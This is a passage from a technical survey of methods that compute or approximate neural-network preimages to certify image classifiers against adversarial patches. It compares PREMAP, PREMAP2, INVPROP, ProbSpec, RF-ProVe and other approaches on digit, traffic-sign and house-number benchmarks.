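Uneven weights make the estimate less reliable because a few samples can dominate it. Björklund and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

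n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

n_eff is 2,000 if all 2,000 weights are equal, 1,800 if half are 1 and half are 0.5, and 200 if 200 are 1 and the rest are 0. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating an n_eff below 1% of the actual sample size as a warning that the program needs far more samples.

For their dark photograph of a traffic sign, they gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than the brightest pixel in the photograph. If p is a patch pixel's brightness, averaged over its three colours, and m is the brightness of the photograph's brightest pixel, the pixel contributes the factor

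1 − max(0, p − m)/(1 − m).

The patch's weight is the product of its pixels' factors. With m = 0.6, a pixel of brightness 0.6 or less contributes 1, and one of brightness 0.8 contributes 0.5. A 3 × 3 patch whose pixels are all at 0.8 has a weight of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The effective sample size was at least 30% of the actual sample size at every patch position, so the uniform samples represented these weights well. Compared with the unweighted run, the time needed to reach the target was an even weaker indicator that a patch lay outside the sign.

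One fully white pixel reduces a patch's weight to zero. Such patches stay in the input region, and the program may certify some of them, but leaving them all uncertified would not lower the weighted ratio. A user worried about reflectors would need different weights or a separate run.

A second example shows how estimates can vary when the effective sample size is small. Björklund and colleagues estimated how often a network predicts a high income for women and for men, using weights from a statistical model of the population. One network had only two hidden neurons, so PREMAP2 could split both and compute the preimage exactly. Its estimates still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points around 58.4% for women and 1.5 points around 69.5% for men. Because the preimage was exact, all of this variation came from sampling. For men, the effective sample size was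 about 7% of the actual sample size.

For a larger network, the two approximations put the shares between 51.1% and 53.2% for women and between 66.9% and 68.5% for men. These ranges are about as wide as the variation between runs, so more splitting would add little without more samples.

Weighting the samples cannot account for patches they don't include. Nearly even sunbeams take up so little of their box that 2,000 uniform samples would almost certainly include none. If only such beams had positive weight, every sample would have zero weight and the estimate would be undefined. A lighting model with a few parameters avoids this problem.

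Any choice of weights is an assumption about which patches occur. If the weights match the damage that signs suffer on the road, the weighted share estimates how often the network will withstand that damage. But an attacker can choose a patch that the user gave almost no weight.

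## Other ways to compute a preimage

PREMAP proves that every input in its certified set is safe, but it misses some safe inputs and only estimates how much it misses. Some other methods miss nothing or prove how much they miss, while others prove less in order to run faster. Nearly all of them start from the same trained network, input region and output condition as PREMAP.

### Listing every linear piece

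Matoba and Fleuret (2020) compute the exact preimage, a union of polytopes, by going through the network's linear pieces. No input remains undecided.

Zhang and colleagues ran this exact method on the car park, using a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. It averaged 3,175 seconds per lot, while PREMAP took about one second. The exact preimages consisted of 7 to 20 polytopes, and PREMAP covered 92% to 96% of each with three or four polytopes. On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, the exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes, while PREMAP averaged 10.8 seconds and 15 polytopes for its under-approximations. The pole-balancing and spacecraft-landing networks, with 128 hidden neurons each, were too large for the exact method.

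The number of linear pieces does not explain why the car park took almost an hour. The 20 neurons have about a million combinations of modes, but the 20 straight lines along which they switch modes divide a square into at most 211 pieces. A program that moved only between neighbouring pieces would have few to search, so it could probably be much faster here. It would not help with a 3 × 3 patch, which can have far too many pieces to list.

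Computing the exact preimage is also hard in theory. Marzari, Corsi, Cicalese and Farinelli proved in 2023 that it is #P-hard. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a solution exists, while solving a #P problem means counting the solutions. Finding one working code is enough to show that a combination lock can be opened, but counting the working codes may require trying every possible code. An efficient algorithm for a #P-hard problem could be used to solve every NP problem efficiently, since the number of solutions shows whether any exist.

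*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* uses this result to argue for probabilistic methods. The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't directly rule out fast approximations. But an algorithm that always certified 90% of the harmful contents would find some whenever they filled any volume, and so settle the NP-complete yes-or-no question. Sampling avoids this difficulty only because it can miss very small harmful sets.

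### Using the output condition inside the network

Linear relaxation normally computes each neuron's limits l and u from the input region alone. The limits can be narrower if they only need to hold for images that satisfy the output condition. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an over-approximation algorithm based on this idea.

For example, suppose a user of the two-pixel network with margin 0.6 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) wants to enclose the contents that make the margin zero or negative. For these contents, the neuron's output h must be at least 0.6.

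1. The neuron's incoming value z lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2.
2. Since h is at least 0.6, z must be at least 0.2.
3. With limits of 0.2 and 1, the neuron is active and h equals z. The condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.6.

This is exactly the set of harmful contents, with an area of 0.08. Here, using the output condition in step 2 has the same effect as a split. Without that step, linear relaxation gives the region x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.2, which is four times as large.

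In a larger network, INVPROP includes the condition through multipliers γ, much as PREMAP includes split conditions through β. In the example, 0.6 − h is at most 0 for every harmful content, so for any γ ≥ 0

z ≥ z + γ(0.6 − h) ≥ z + γ(0.6 − (z + 1)/2).

With γ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.2. PREMAP2 also works backwards from a condition to earlier layers, but it starts from the sign of a split neuron rather than from the output.

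Tighter bounds in a late layer can tighten those in earlier layers, which can then improve the late layer's bounds again, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. In one control task, this shrank the over-approximation's volume by four orders of magnitude. According to Kotha and colleagues, the computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. Zhang and colleagues note that PREMAP's computation grows only linearly with depth, and they consider depth the main limit on INVPROP.

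Once it has the neuron limits, INVPROP encloses the preimage in a convex polytope whose sides face directions the user chooses. Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions for two inputs and recommend a simple box for many inputs. A box would give little information about a patch, because if every value of each pixel occurs in some harmful content, the smallest box around the harmful contents is the entire patch region. Splitting the input region gives a closer fit, but Björklund and colleagues point out that this scales poorly to images.

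The narrower limits also cannot directly produce an under-approximation, because they hold only for images that satisfy the condition. In the example, z ≥ 0.2 is false for a black patch. The limits still work for enclosing the harmful contents, because a black patch is not one of them. To certify safe contents, a user can enclose the contents that lead to each rival class. For a traffic sign this takes 42 enclosures, and any contents outside all of them leave the sign's class unchanged.

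Zhang and colleagues used this workaround to under-approximate the car park's preimages. For three controllers, they compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP that supports both kinds of approximation. They aimed for a ratio of at least 0.75 for under-approximations and at most 1.25 for over-approximations.

| Task | INVPROP, under | PREMAP, under | INVPROP, over | PREMAP, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
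| Cartpole | 0.760 in 20 s | 0.766 in 13 s | 1.119 in 225 s | 1.242 in 6 s |
| Lunarlander | 0.756 in 325 s | 0.759 in 8 s | 1.378 in 358 s | 1.247 in 50 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.441 in 361 s | 0.765 in 13 s | 1.876 in 361 s | 1.232 in 9 s |

PREMAP met every target and was always faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how it chooses subregions and splits, so the comparison is little evidence of the value of using the output condition. INVPROP's over-approximation for Cartpole was tighter, though PREMAP had stopped as soon as it met the target. INVPROP was also slightly tighter and faster when over-approximating the car park. Both groups suggest combining INVPROP's bounds with PREMAP's kind of splitting.

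INVPROP has already helped with yes-or-no verification of image networks, where the output condition is that the network makes a mistake. Kotha and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN and tested the combination on an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. With a limit of five minutes per case, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 of 116 difficult cases, and it proved 54 when INVPROP was applied to the last two intermediate layers.

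### Certified outliers and non-outliers

A preimage can also show which inputs a network will leave unclassified. Kotha and colleagues trained a network to classify points in a plane. It computes a score for each of two ordinary classes, y₀ and y₁, and a third score, y₂, for outliers, which are inputs unlike the training data. The network classifies a point if the higher of y₀ and y₁ exceeds y₂.

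This condition holds when either ordinary score is high enough, so it is not a list of inequalities that must all hold. One extra ReLU solves the problem, because

max(y₀, y₁) = y₁ + ReLU(y₀ − y₁).

The same technique could express "the network does not output Speed Limit 45", but this would take 41 extra ReLUs to find the highest of the 42 other scores.

INVPROP took under four seconds to enclose the accepted points in a polytope 4.39 times as large as the true set. An exact integer-programming solver reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes. A single polytope could not fit much more tightly, because the set of accepted points is not convex. When INVPROP divided the plane into four quadrants, it reached a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds.

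Every point outside this over-approximation is a certified outlier, meaning the network provably rejects it. The over-approximation cannot certify that the network accepts any point, so Björklund and colleagues use PREMAP2 to compute an under-approximation as well. Its members are certified non-outliers. Both certificates are about the detector's decision, which may still be wrong. If the network accepts a strange input, the detector is flawed, and the under-approximation can reveal a whole region of strange inputs that the network provably accepts.

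### Proving a probability with boxes

ProbSpec, by Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a random input satisfies the output condition. It splits the input region into boxes and uses bounds on the network to find boxes that are entirely safe (every input satisfies the condition) or entirely harmful (no input does). The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower limit, and one minus the total probability of the harmful boxes is the upper limit. For uniformly random inputs, a box's probability is its share of the input region's volume, so the limits can be computed without sampling.

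In the two-pixel example, 92% of the contents are safe. Cutting the square into quarters leaves only the brightest quarter undecided. Two more rounds of quartering the undecided boxes give 16 boxes in total and prove that the safe share is between 84.4% and 95.3%. PREMAP certified the full 92% with three boxes, because its polytopes can follow a slanted boundary inside a box.

The safe boxes also form an under-approximation of the preimage, and the region without the harmful boxes forms an over-approximation. For patches, this would give a proven percentage, which PREMAP2 lacks. But ProbSpec relies on input splitting, which produces too many boxes even for a 3 × 3 patch.

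### Boxes that are probably almost safe

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* introduces RF-ProVe, which also produces boxes but tests them with samples instead of proving them safe. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees on the results. Each split in a tree cuts the range of one input, and each path through the tree ends in a box. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training sample satisfies the condition, then tests them again with new samples.

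The number of new samples follows from the same calculation as the rule of three. RF-ProVe requires at least 99.5% of a box to be safe and accepts a 0.1% chance that a box below that threshold passes, so it needs 1,379 samples per box.

Both methods estimate their coverage from samples, but RF-ProVe's guarantee about the members of the certified set is also statistical, because each box may contain some inputs that violate the condition.

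In return, RF-ProVe is fast. On Dubinsrejoin, where PREMAP fell short of its 90% target after more than ten minutes, RF-ProVe reached 90.1% in 66 seconds with 136 boxes. About 0.3% of the certified volume was wrong, compared with 3.4% without the second round of samples.

The stated confidence applies to each box separately, so a few bad boxes could pass by chance when there are thousands of candidates. This is easy to fix, since testing 32,000 candidates with a joint confidence of 99.9% would take only about 3,450 samples per box. The algorithm also skips drawing new samples if a box already contains enough training samples. That weakens the guarantee, since the algorithm selected the box because those samples passed.

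The paper leaves out images, arguing that they are less meaningful for this kind of safety analysis and would add difficulty without much insight. It includes an artificial problem with up to 30 inputs, more than the 27 values in a 3 × 3 colour patch. Coverage on that problem stayed above 75% and errors below 5%. But the trees in the main experiments split at most five times on any path, so a box for a 3 × 3 patch would leave at least 22 values unrestricted. It could be safe only if the other five determined the class.

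The larger problem is that an attacker can search for rare harmful patch contents. If one patch content in a million were harmful, the 20,000 training samples would probably include none. RF-ProVe would then certify the entire patch region, including the harmful contents, and its guarantee would still be correct.

Statistical preimages are less risky when a proof follows. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a controlled system will stay safe. They use a method based on RF-ProVe to find regions where the network wrongly marks states as safe, and train it on examples from those regions. They check each example exactly before using it, and a separate exact verifier provides the final guarantee, so a missed region can slow the training but cannot produce a false certificate.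 On all their benchmarks, certification took less time than with examples from an ordinary gradient search. The inputs were states of control systems, such as a small racing car, rather than images.

### Estimated limits on the neurons

Sampling can also tighten the linear bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which runs random inputs through the network and records the smallest and largest incoming value of each neuron. It uses these values to set the limits l and u. The sampled range is usually narrower than the proven one, so the relaxation is tighter.

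Here the bounds on the network become statistical. Suppose a neuron's true range is −1 to 1, but the samples only range from −1 to 0.9. The upper line based on the sampled range gives 0.947 at z = 1, where the ReLU's true output is 1, so the line is no longer an upper bound, and neither is anything computed from it. If PREMAP used sampled limits, its polytopes would look the same but might contain images that change class.

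For images of digits and everyday objects, PT-LiRPA certified changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, with at least 99% confidence. It also certified changes up to 3.31 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method did, and up to 2.26 times as large as another. It gives a yes-or-no answer for a whole region rather than a preimage. These tests allowed small changes to every pixel.

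Patches make the neuron limits harder to estimate. For example, a neuron that adds up the 27 values of a 3 × 3 patch can receive anything from 0, for a plain black sticker, to 27, for a plain white one, but 10,000 random patches would give values only between about 8 and 19. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large and small values, to bound how far the true limits may lie beyond the sampled ones. For this neuron, they would have to raise the upper limit from about 19 to 27.

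### Predictors with an exact preimage by design

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoid the search by training a different kind of predictor. Their model, TRIO, has Q components and outputs a single number:

F(x) = the smallest of β_r + φ_r(d_r(x)), for r from 1 to Q.

Here d_r(x) is the distance from x to the component's centre, measured on a scale that can differ by direction. The function φ_r starts at 0, increases with distance, and can be a small neural network. Training sets the centres, the scales, the constants β_r and the functions φ_r.

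An output condition of the form F(x) ≤ t holds when at least one component is at most t. Since φ_r always increases, this means x lies within a certain distance of that component's centre. For example, if β_r = 0.2, φ_r(d) = 2d² and t = 1, the distance can be at most √0.4, or about 0.63. Each component contributes one ellipsoid or nothing, and the exact preimage is the union of these ellipsoids. Changing t only changes their radii.

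Hess and Feuerriegel tested TRIO on a function of two inputs. TRIO computed its own preimage in 0.01 seconds, and this set had a 96% overlap with the true function's preimage. They also trained a ReLU network with a similar number of parameters and applied PREMAP2 to it with input splitting. PREMAP2 certified 80% of that network's preimage in 117 seconds, and doubling its refinement budget did not improve this. The plateau is surprising because smaller boxes should keep tightening the bounds when there are only two inputs, so it may be due to the settings. The comparison is also between two different predictors, because TRIO cannot compute the preimage of an existing ReLU network.

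The five inputs in their most realistic test were the amounts of power that five renewable generators fed into an electricity grid. TRIO took 7 milliseconds to find the largest total power that its learned model predicted to be safe, and a physical simulation confirmed that the solution was safe in every run. An exact solver took about 11 seconds with a ReLU network and found slightly higher totals, but some of them broke the grid's limits.

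To certify traffic signs this way, a user would have to replace the classifier with TRIO. If TRIO could learn to classify signs, patches would be easy to handle, because fixing the pixels outside the patch turns each ellipsoid into an ellipsoid over the patch values alone. But learning the function is difficult. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function, but with Q components and d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to Q^(−1/d). Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many components with two inputs and 134 million times as many with 27, and a traffic-sign classifier has 3,072 inputs.

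## Results on digits, traffic signs and house numbers

The main patch experiments with preimage approximation use small images and small networks. Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on handwritten digits, and Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on colour photographs of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects.

### Patches on a handwritten digit

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The network has six layers of 100 neurons and comes from the 2022 annual verification competition. Each pixel in the patch could take any value from black to white. PREMAP split neurons until the under-approximation covered 75% of the preimage or the run reached its iteration limit.

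| Patch | Free values | Polytopes | Approximation ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.6 s |
| 4 × 4, centre | 16 | 678 | 0.43 | 514 s |
| 7 × 7, corner | 49 | 7 | 0.86 | 6.2 s |
| 8 × 7, corner | 56 | 954 | 0.21 | 677 s |

For the 3 × 3 patch, the first polytope covered the whole preimage, judging by the samples, so PREMAP didn't need to split. When the patch had seven more pixels, PREMAP could not finish in either position.

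The number of free pixels is a poor predictor of difficulty. PREMAP handled 49 pixels in the corner far more easily than 16 in the centre. It also did better than on the central patch when all 784 pixels could vary by up to 0.09, reaching the 75% target with 563 polytopes in 366 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels have more influence on the network's output, so a central patch leaves more neurons unstable. This fits MNIST, where digits are centred on a black background.

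These results use the multipliers β, which enforce the split conditions. Without them, the ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.38 for the 4 × 4 patch and from 0.21 to 0.03 for the 8 × 7 patch. The multipliers lengthened the run for the 8 × 7 patch by 38%, although Zhang and colleagues call the extra computation marginal.

Over-approximations were feasible for much larger patches.

| Patch | Share of the image | Target ratio | Polytopes | Ratio reached | Time |
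|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, centre | 13% | 1.1 | 387 | 1.099 | 282 s |
| 11 × 11, centre | 15% | 1.25 | 317 | 1.249 | 213 s |
| 16 × 15, corner | 31% | 1.05 | 616 | 1.050 | 350 s |
| 16 × 16, corner | 33% | 1.25 | 285 | 1.249 | 176 s |

Zhang and colleagues set stricter targets for the 10 × 10 and 16 × 15 patches because the usual one, 1.25, was too easy. For each of these patches, the entire input region already had at most 1.25 times the volume of the preimage, which means that at least 80% of the possible patch contents keep the digit's class. Random noise in the 16 × 15 patch, which covers almost a third of the image, would therefore leave the prediction unchanged at least 80% of the time.

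The 11 × 11 and 16 × 16 patches needed splitting to reach a ratio of 1.25, so fewer than 80% of their contents are safe. How much of the region PREMAP proved harmful depends on the exact safe share. An over-approximation with a ratio of 1.249 excludes 13% of the region if that share is 70%, but only about 0.2% if it is 79.9%.

### PREMAP2 on three collections of photographs

Björklund and colleagues used three collections of 32 × 32 pixel colour images: GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles in ten classes). For each collection they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one. They drew images evenly from the classes and gave each a patch with a random position and size, between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels.

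Each combination of image and patch is one case. The program ran for up to ten minutes per case on four processor cores and one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card from 2018. A case counted as completed if the program reached a ratio of 0.9 for an under-approximation or 1.1 for an over-approximation within that time.

On the traffic signs, Björklund and colleagues also ran the original PREMAP and ProbSpec, the method that proves probabilities with boxes, under the same stopping rule. They report separate results for hard cases, in which at least one of the three programs had to split the region. The next table shows the share of under-approximations each program completed.

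| Network | Cases | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Fully connected | hard | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional | all | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Convolutional | hard | 30% | 68% | 5% |

ProbSpec did poorly because it splits only on inputs. Judging by the table, about 27% of the fully connected cases and 8% of the convolutional ones needed no splits by any program, and these easy cases account for most of ProbSpec's completions. ProbSpec was designed to compute probabilities for networks with few inputs, so this comparison tests whether input splitting extends to patches, not how well ProbSpec handles the problems it was built for.

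PREMAP2's average ratio was 0.88 for the fully connected network and 0.71 for the convolutional one, compared with 0.54 and 0.37 for PREMAP. Completed and unfinished cases differed sharply. PREMAP2 completed 70% of the convolutional cases with a ratio of at least 0.9, which contributes at least 0.63 to the average of 0.71, so the unfinished 30% must have averaged less than 0.3. By the same calculation, PREMAP's unfinished convolutional cases averaged less than 0.1. Stopping early always leaves a valid under-approximation, but many of the under-approximations in these unfinished cases were probably almost empty.

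PREMAP2 was also faster on the fully connected network, averaging 109 seconds per case compared with 204 seconds on the convolutional one. These averages include the cases that ran out of time. If those used nearly the full ten minutes, the completed cases averaged less than a minute on either network.

### How large the improvement is

Björklund and colleagues write in their introduction that completion rates on patches "increase threefold for non-trivial cases". Their table shows a smaller gain for under-approximations. The completion rate on hard cases rose from 32% to 79% for the fully connected network, a factor of 2.5, and from 30% to 68% for the convolutional one, a factor of 2.3. Over all cases, the rates rose by factors of 1.7 and 1.9, respectively.

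The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which used 500 cases for each network. In that version, the number of completed hard cases rose from 61 to 174 of 292 for the fully connected network (a factor of 2.9) and from 54 to 185 of 342 for the convolutional one (a factor of 3.4).

That version compared only the old and new PREMAP. Adding ProbSpec changed which cases count as hard, because a case that PREMAP finishes without splitting now counts as hard if ProbSpec has to split. This raises PREMAP's completion rate on hard cases and makes the improvement look smaller. The new definition cannot explain all of the differences, because PREMAP's completion rate over all cases fell between versions, from 70% to 50% on the fully connected network and from 49% to 36% on the convolutional one.

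For over-approximations, the gain on hard cases is much more than threefold.

| Network | Cases | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| Fully connected | hard | 4% | 61% | 0% |
| Convolutional | all | 89% | 94% | 89% |
| Convolutional | hard | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The high success rates over all cases come mostly from trivial cases, in which the preimage nearly filled the input region from the start. About 85% of the fully connected cases and 89% of the convolutional ones needed no splitting, and these were the only cases ProbSpec completed.

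The figures for hard over-approximations also come from very few cases. For the fully connected network, the standard deviations reported with the rates are consistent with a sample of 23 cases, of which PREMAP completed one and PREMAP2 completed 14. PREMAP2 is clearly better here, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

In some of the hard cases, the patch changes the class most of the time. ProbSpec's over-approximations for the convolutional network were on average 17.6 times as large as the preimage in these cases. An over-approximation cannot be larger than the input region, so in at least one case fewer than 6% of the patch's possible contents gave the required class. Such a patch may cover a decisive part of the sign, or the network may have been close to a mistake, or already making one, before the patch was added.

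### Central patches and convolutional networks

Björklund and colleagues divided the patches into inner ones, whose centres lie within 10 pixels of the image's centre, and outer ones. They plotted how long each under-approximation took on all three datasets. For traffic signs and house numbers, the inner patches were much harder.

The sign or digit is in the middle of these images, so a patch near the edge often covers only background. If the background barely affects the scores, the margins hardly change with the patch's content, and the first linear bounds may already prove that the margins stay positive. A patch over the sign or digit can change the margins a lot and makes more neurons unstable. Some house-number photographs also show neighbouring digits beside the one the network has to read, so the network learns to disregard the edges, which makes patches there easier to certify.

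The convolutional networks took longer than the fully connected ones even though they have far fewer weights. Based on the published layer sizes, the convolutional traffic-sign network has about 47,000 weights and the fully connected one about 1.1 million. But the convolutional network has 33,664 ReLU neurons, compared with 900 in the fully connected one.

A patch affects only some of these neurons, because each first-layer neuron takes its input from a 3 × 3 pixel window. A 3 × 3 patch overlaps 25 window positions with 32 neurons each, so it can change at most 800 of the 28,800 neurons in the first layer. A 6 × 6 patch can change up to 2,048. The effect of either patch spreads through the later layers, bringing the total to about 2,200 neurons for the smaller patch and up to about 4,350 for the larger one. This is several times as many as in the fully connected network, so PREMAP2 has more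 limits to compute and more neurons to split.

Björklund and colleagues describe the convolutional networks as more robust because their preimages more often fill nearly the whole region. The fully connected traffic-sign network is easier to certify than the convolutional one, but random patches change its classification more often. The convolutional network's lower completion rate therefore does not mean that it is easier to fool.

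### What a completed case establishes

A completed under-approximation covers an estimated 90% or more of the safe contents for one image and one patch position, but harmful contents may remain outside it. The 85% and 70% completion rates therefore don't measure how many signs withstand every patch. An unfinished case doesn't show that the network is vulnerable, because every content of that patch might be safe but the bounds too loose to prove it in ten minutes.

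Björklund and colleagues trained the networks on images with varied brightness and hue until test accuracy levelled off, usually after about 50 passes through the data, but they don't report the accuracy reached on clean images. Robustness alone is easy to achieve. A network that classified every image as a stop sign would complete every "still a stop sign" case immediately, with a ratio of 1. Without the clean accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether the more robust convolutional network also classifies signs more accurately, or how accurate either network is.

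The published rates also combine all patch sizes. On the handwritten digit, the method succeeded in seconds for one patch but failed after several minutes for a patch with seven more pixels, so the rate for 3 × 3 patches could be far higher than for 6 × 6 patches. For house numbers and everyday objects, the paper graphs its results but does not list completion rates.

A certificate may not cover every rival class. The program's instructions, reproduced in the *Premap2* entry of the open-source software catalogue ecosyste.ms, include an example that certifies a fully connected network against all other classes. The patch example, for a convolutional network, certifies only against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score on the original image. This replaces a traffic sign's 42 inequalities with one and makes the proof easier, but it proves only that the runner-up does not overtake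 the original class. If a stop sign's runner-up is "yield", some of the certified patch contents could still make the network output a speed limit.

### A sunbeam on a stop sign

The patches in these tests were rectangles whose pixels could take any colour. Björklund and colleagues tested the triangular sunbeam separately, on one stop sign from the traffic-sign collection, again with a target ratio of 0.9.

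PREMAP2 certified nothing at first because the lower bounds over the full region were so loose that the polytope was empty. It took a number of splits before any part of the region was certified. Coverage then rose quickly but slowed as it approached the target, because each further split affects only a small subregion, and even a perfect result there adds little to the total. Björklund and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of PREMAP2, and they had to plot time on a logarithmic scale to show the whole run.

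The initial delay partly explains why so many unfinished cases had ratios near zero. If a run reaches the time limit during this delay, its splitting has not yet certified any contents. A run that has certified nothing after five minutes may therefore be close to rapid progress or may need hours more, and the ratio does not show which.

The sunbeam run shows that PREMAP2 can handle an irregularly shaped patch with a different range for every pixel. Björklund and colleagues demonstrate this on a single image and do not report a completion rate for sunbeams on other signs.

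### Finding the parts of a sign that matter

A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to cover part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the covered part was important. But the result depends on what replaces the covered pixels. A grey square, a black square and a blurred copy of the surroundings can lead to different explanations, and some replacements look unlike anything in the training data.

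Björklund and colleagues avoid choosing one replacement by considering every possible content of the covered area. They moved a 4 × 4 patch over a grid covering a speed-limit sign whose first digit is a 5, and ran PREMAP2 at each position. This gave three maps of the sign:

- the estimated share of patch contents that keep the class
- the approximation ratio that PREMAP2 reached within ten minutes
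- the number of splitting passes it used.

In the first map, the prediction stayed the same for nearly all patch contents at almost every position, and only one patch near the 5 stood out slightly. The other two maps highlighted more of the area around the 5, where PREMAP2 needed more passes or failed to reach its target. Björklund and colleagues attribute this to the other speed-limit signs differing only in their first digit, so that the network has to react strongly to small changes there. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that ratios were low where two patches together could turn the 5 into an 8.

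The share of safe contents measures importance most directly, but it comes from random samples rather than from the certificate. It also depends on the replacement pattern, which is coloured noise, so a position can look unimportant even if a carefully drawn black stroke there would change the 5 into another digit.

The ratio and the number of passes come from the certification process and measure how hard the network is to bound at each position, which is only indirectly related to importance. A position may be hard to bound because the patch can change the prediction, or because the patch destabilizes many neurons whose effects cancel out.

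To check whether these maps highlight the right regions, Björklund and colleagues built composite images from one traffic sign and three CIFAR-10 pictures, each filling one quadrant. They trained a convolutional network to classify the sign, which appeared in a random quadrant during training and always in the top left during the test. A good explanation should highlight only the top left quadrant of a test image, since the other three pictures have nothing to do with the label.

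Averaged over many images, the share of safe contents highlighted only patches in the correct quadrant. But in roughly one fifth of the explanations, no patch the program tried changed the prediction at any position, so every position had an estimated safe share of 100% and the map did not rank them. In these cases, the network may rely on several parts of the sign, so that covering any one of them leaves enough information, or the harmful contents may be too rare for random sampling to find.

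Björklund and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, the time PREMAP2 needs to reach a ratio of 0.9. When PREMAP2 ran out of time on a position, they extrapolated this time from the ratio it had reached. The sunbeam run suggests that this extrapolation is rough, because a ratio near zero early in a run is a poor guide to how much longer the program will need.

They compared the result with three established explanation methods on 20 new composite images:

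- SHAP hides many combinations of image parts and estimates how much each part contributes to the score. Here it filled hidden parts by extending the surrounding colours.
- LIME also hides random combinations of parts, then fits a simple linear model to the changes in the score. It used the same grid as PREMAP2 and replaced hidden parts with grey.
- LRP passes the score backwards through the network's layers and divides it among the individual pixels.

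For each method, they ranked the pixels by importance and measured what fraction of the top-ranked ones lay in the sign's quadrant. The quadrant contains 25% of the pixels, so a random ranking would score about 25%, and a perfect one would score 100% for any selection up to the quadrant's size.

The pixels that PREMAP2 ranked by safe share alone always lay in the correct quadrant, but some images had no ranking. With time as a second criterion, every image had a ranking, and the results were close to those of SHAP, which did better than LIME and LRP. LIME highlighted many irrelevant pixels, and LRP often highlighted edges, including those in the unrelated pictures.

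The test shows that PREMAP2's ranking can find the sign among unrelated pictures, but not whether it finds the right part of the sign, such as the first digit of a speed limit. The 20 images are also too few to distinguish methods with similar scores.

SHAP, LIME and LRP took at most a couple of seconds per image. PREMAP2 can take up to ten minutes per patch position, and covering a 32 × 32 image with non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches takes 64 positions, so one map could take almost 11 hours if the positions are processed one after another. But unlike the other three methods, PREMAP2 provides a set of provably safe patch contents at every position where it made progress.

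## Other guarantees against patches

Preimage approximation takes a trained classifier, one image and one patch position, and works out which patch contents are safe. Most research on certified patch defences instead aims to build a system that gives the right answer whatever the patch contains and wherever the attacker puts it.

The usual test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker knows the defence fully and may add one square patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The patch has 37,249 possible positions and 3,072 colour values that the attacker can choose. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly both without a patch and, provably, under every such patch. This guarantee is called certified recovery. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, which allows the system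 to output a wrong class under attack only if it also gives a warning.

### Training a network to suit its bounds

The earliest certified patch defence, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020, is also the closest to PREMAP in method. It uses interval bounds, which carry a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. These bounds are so loose that they prove very little about an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues made them part of the training. Training lets the pixels in a patch vary freely, computes the worst margin that the intervals allow and adjusts the weights to improve it, so that the bounds can prove something about the trained network.

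That network classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the method needs a separate pass for every patch position, according to *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021). *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the training takes so much computation that it works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

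Later defences did much better against the same 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. Metzen and Yatsura reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser, with a much larger network, reached 98.7% clean accuracy and 89.1% certified accuracy. Neither defence relies on numerical bounds for the neurons.

### Counting local votes

Metzen and Yatsura limit the network's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given local output. If each output depends only on a small window, a small patch can affect only a few outputs.

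For example, a network might classify each 5 × 5 window of a 32 × 32 traffic-sign image separately, with one vote per window. There are 28 × 28 = 784 windows. A 3 × 3 patch overlaps at most 7 × 7 = 49 of them, so it can change at most 49 votes. If the clean image gets 450 votes for stop, 300 for yield and 34 for other classes, then in the worst case the patch moves 49 votes from stop to yield, and stop still wins by 401 to 349.

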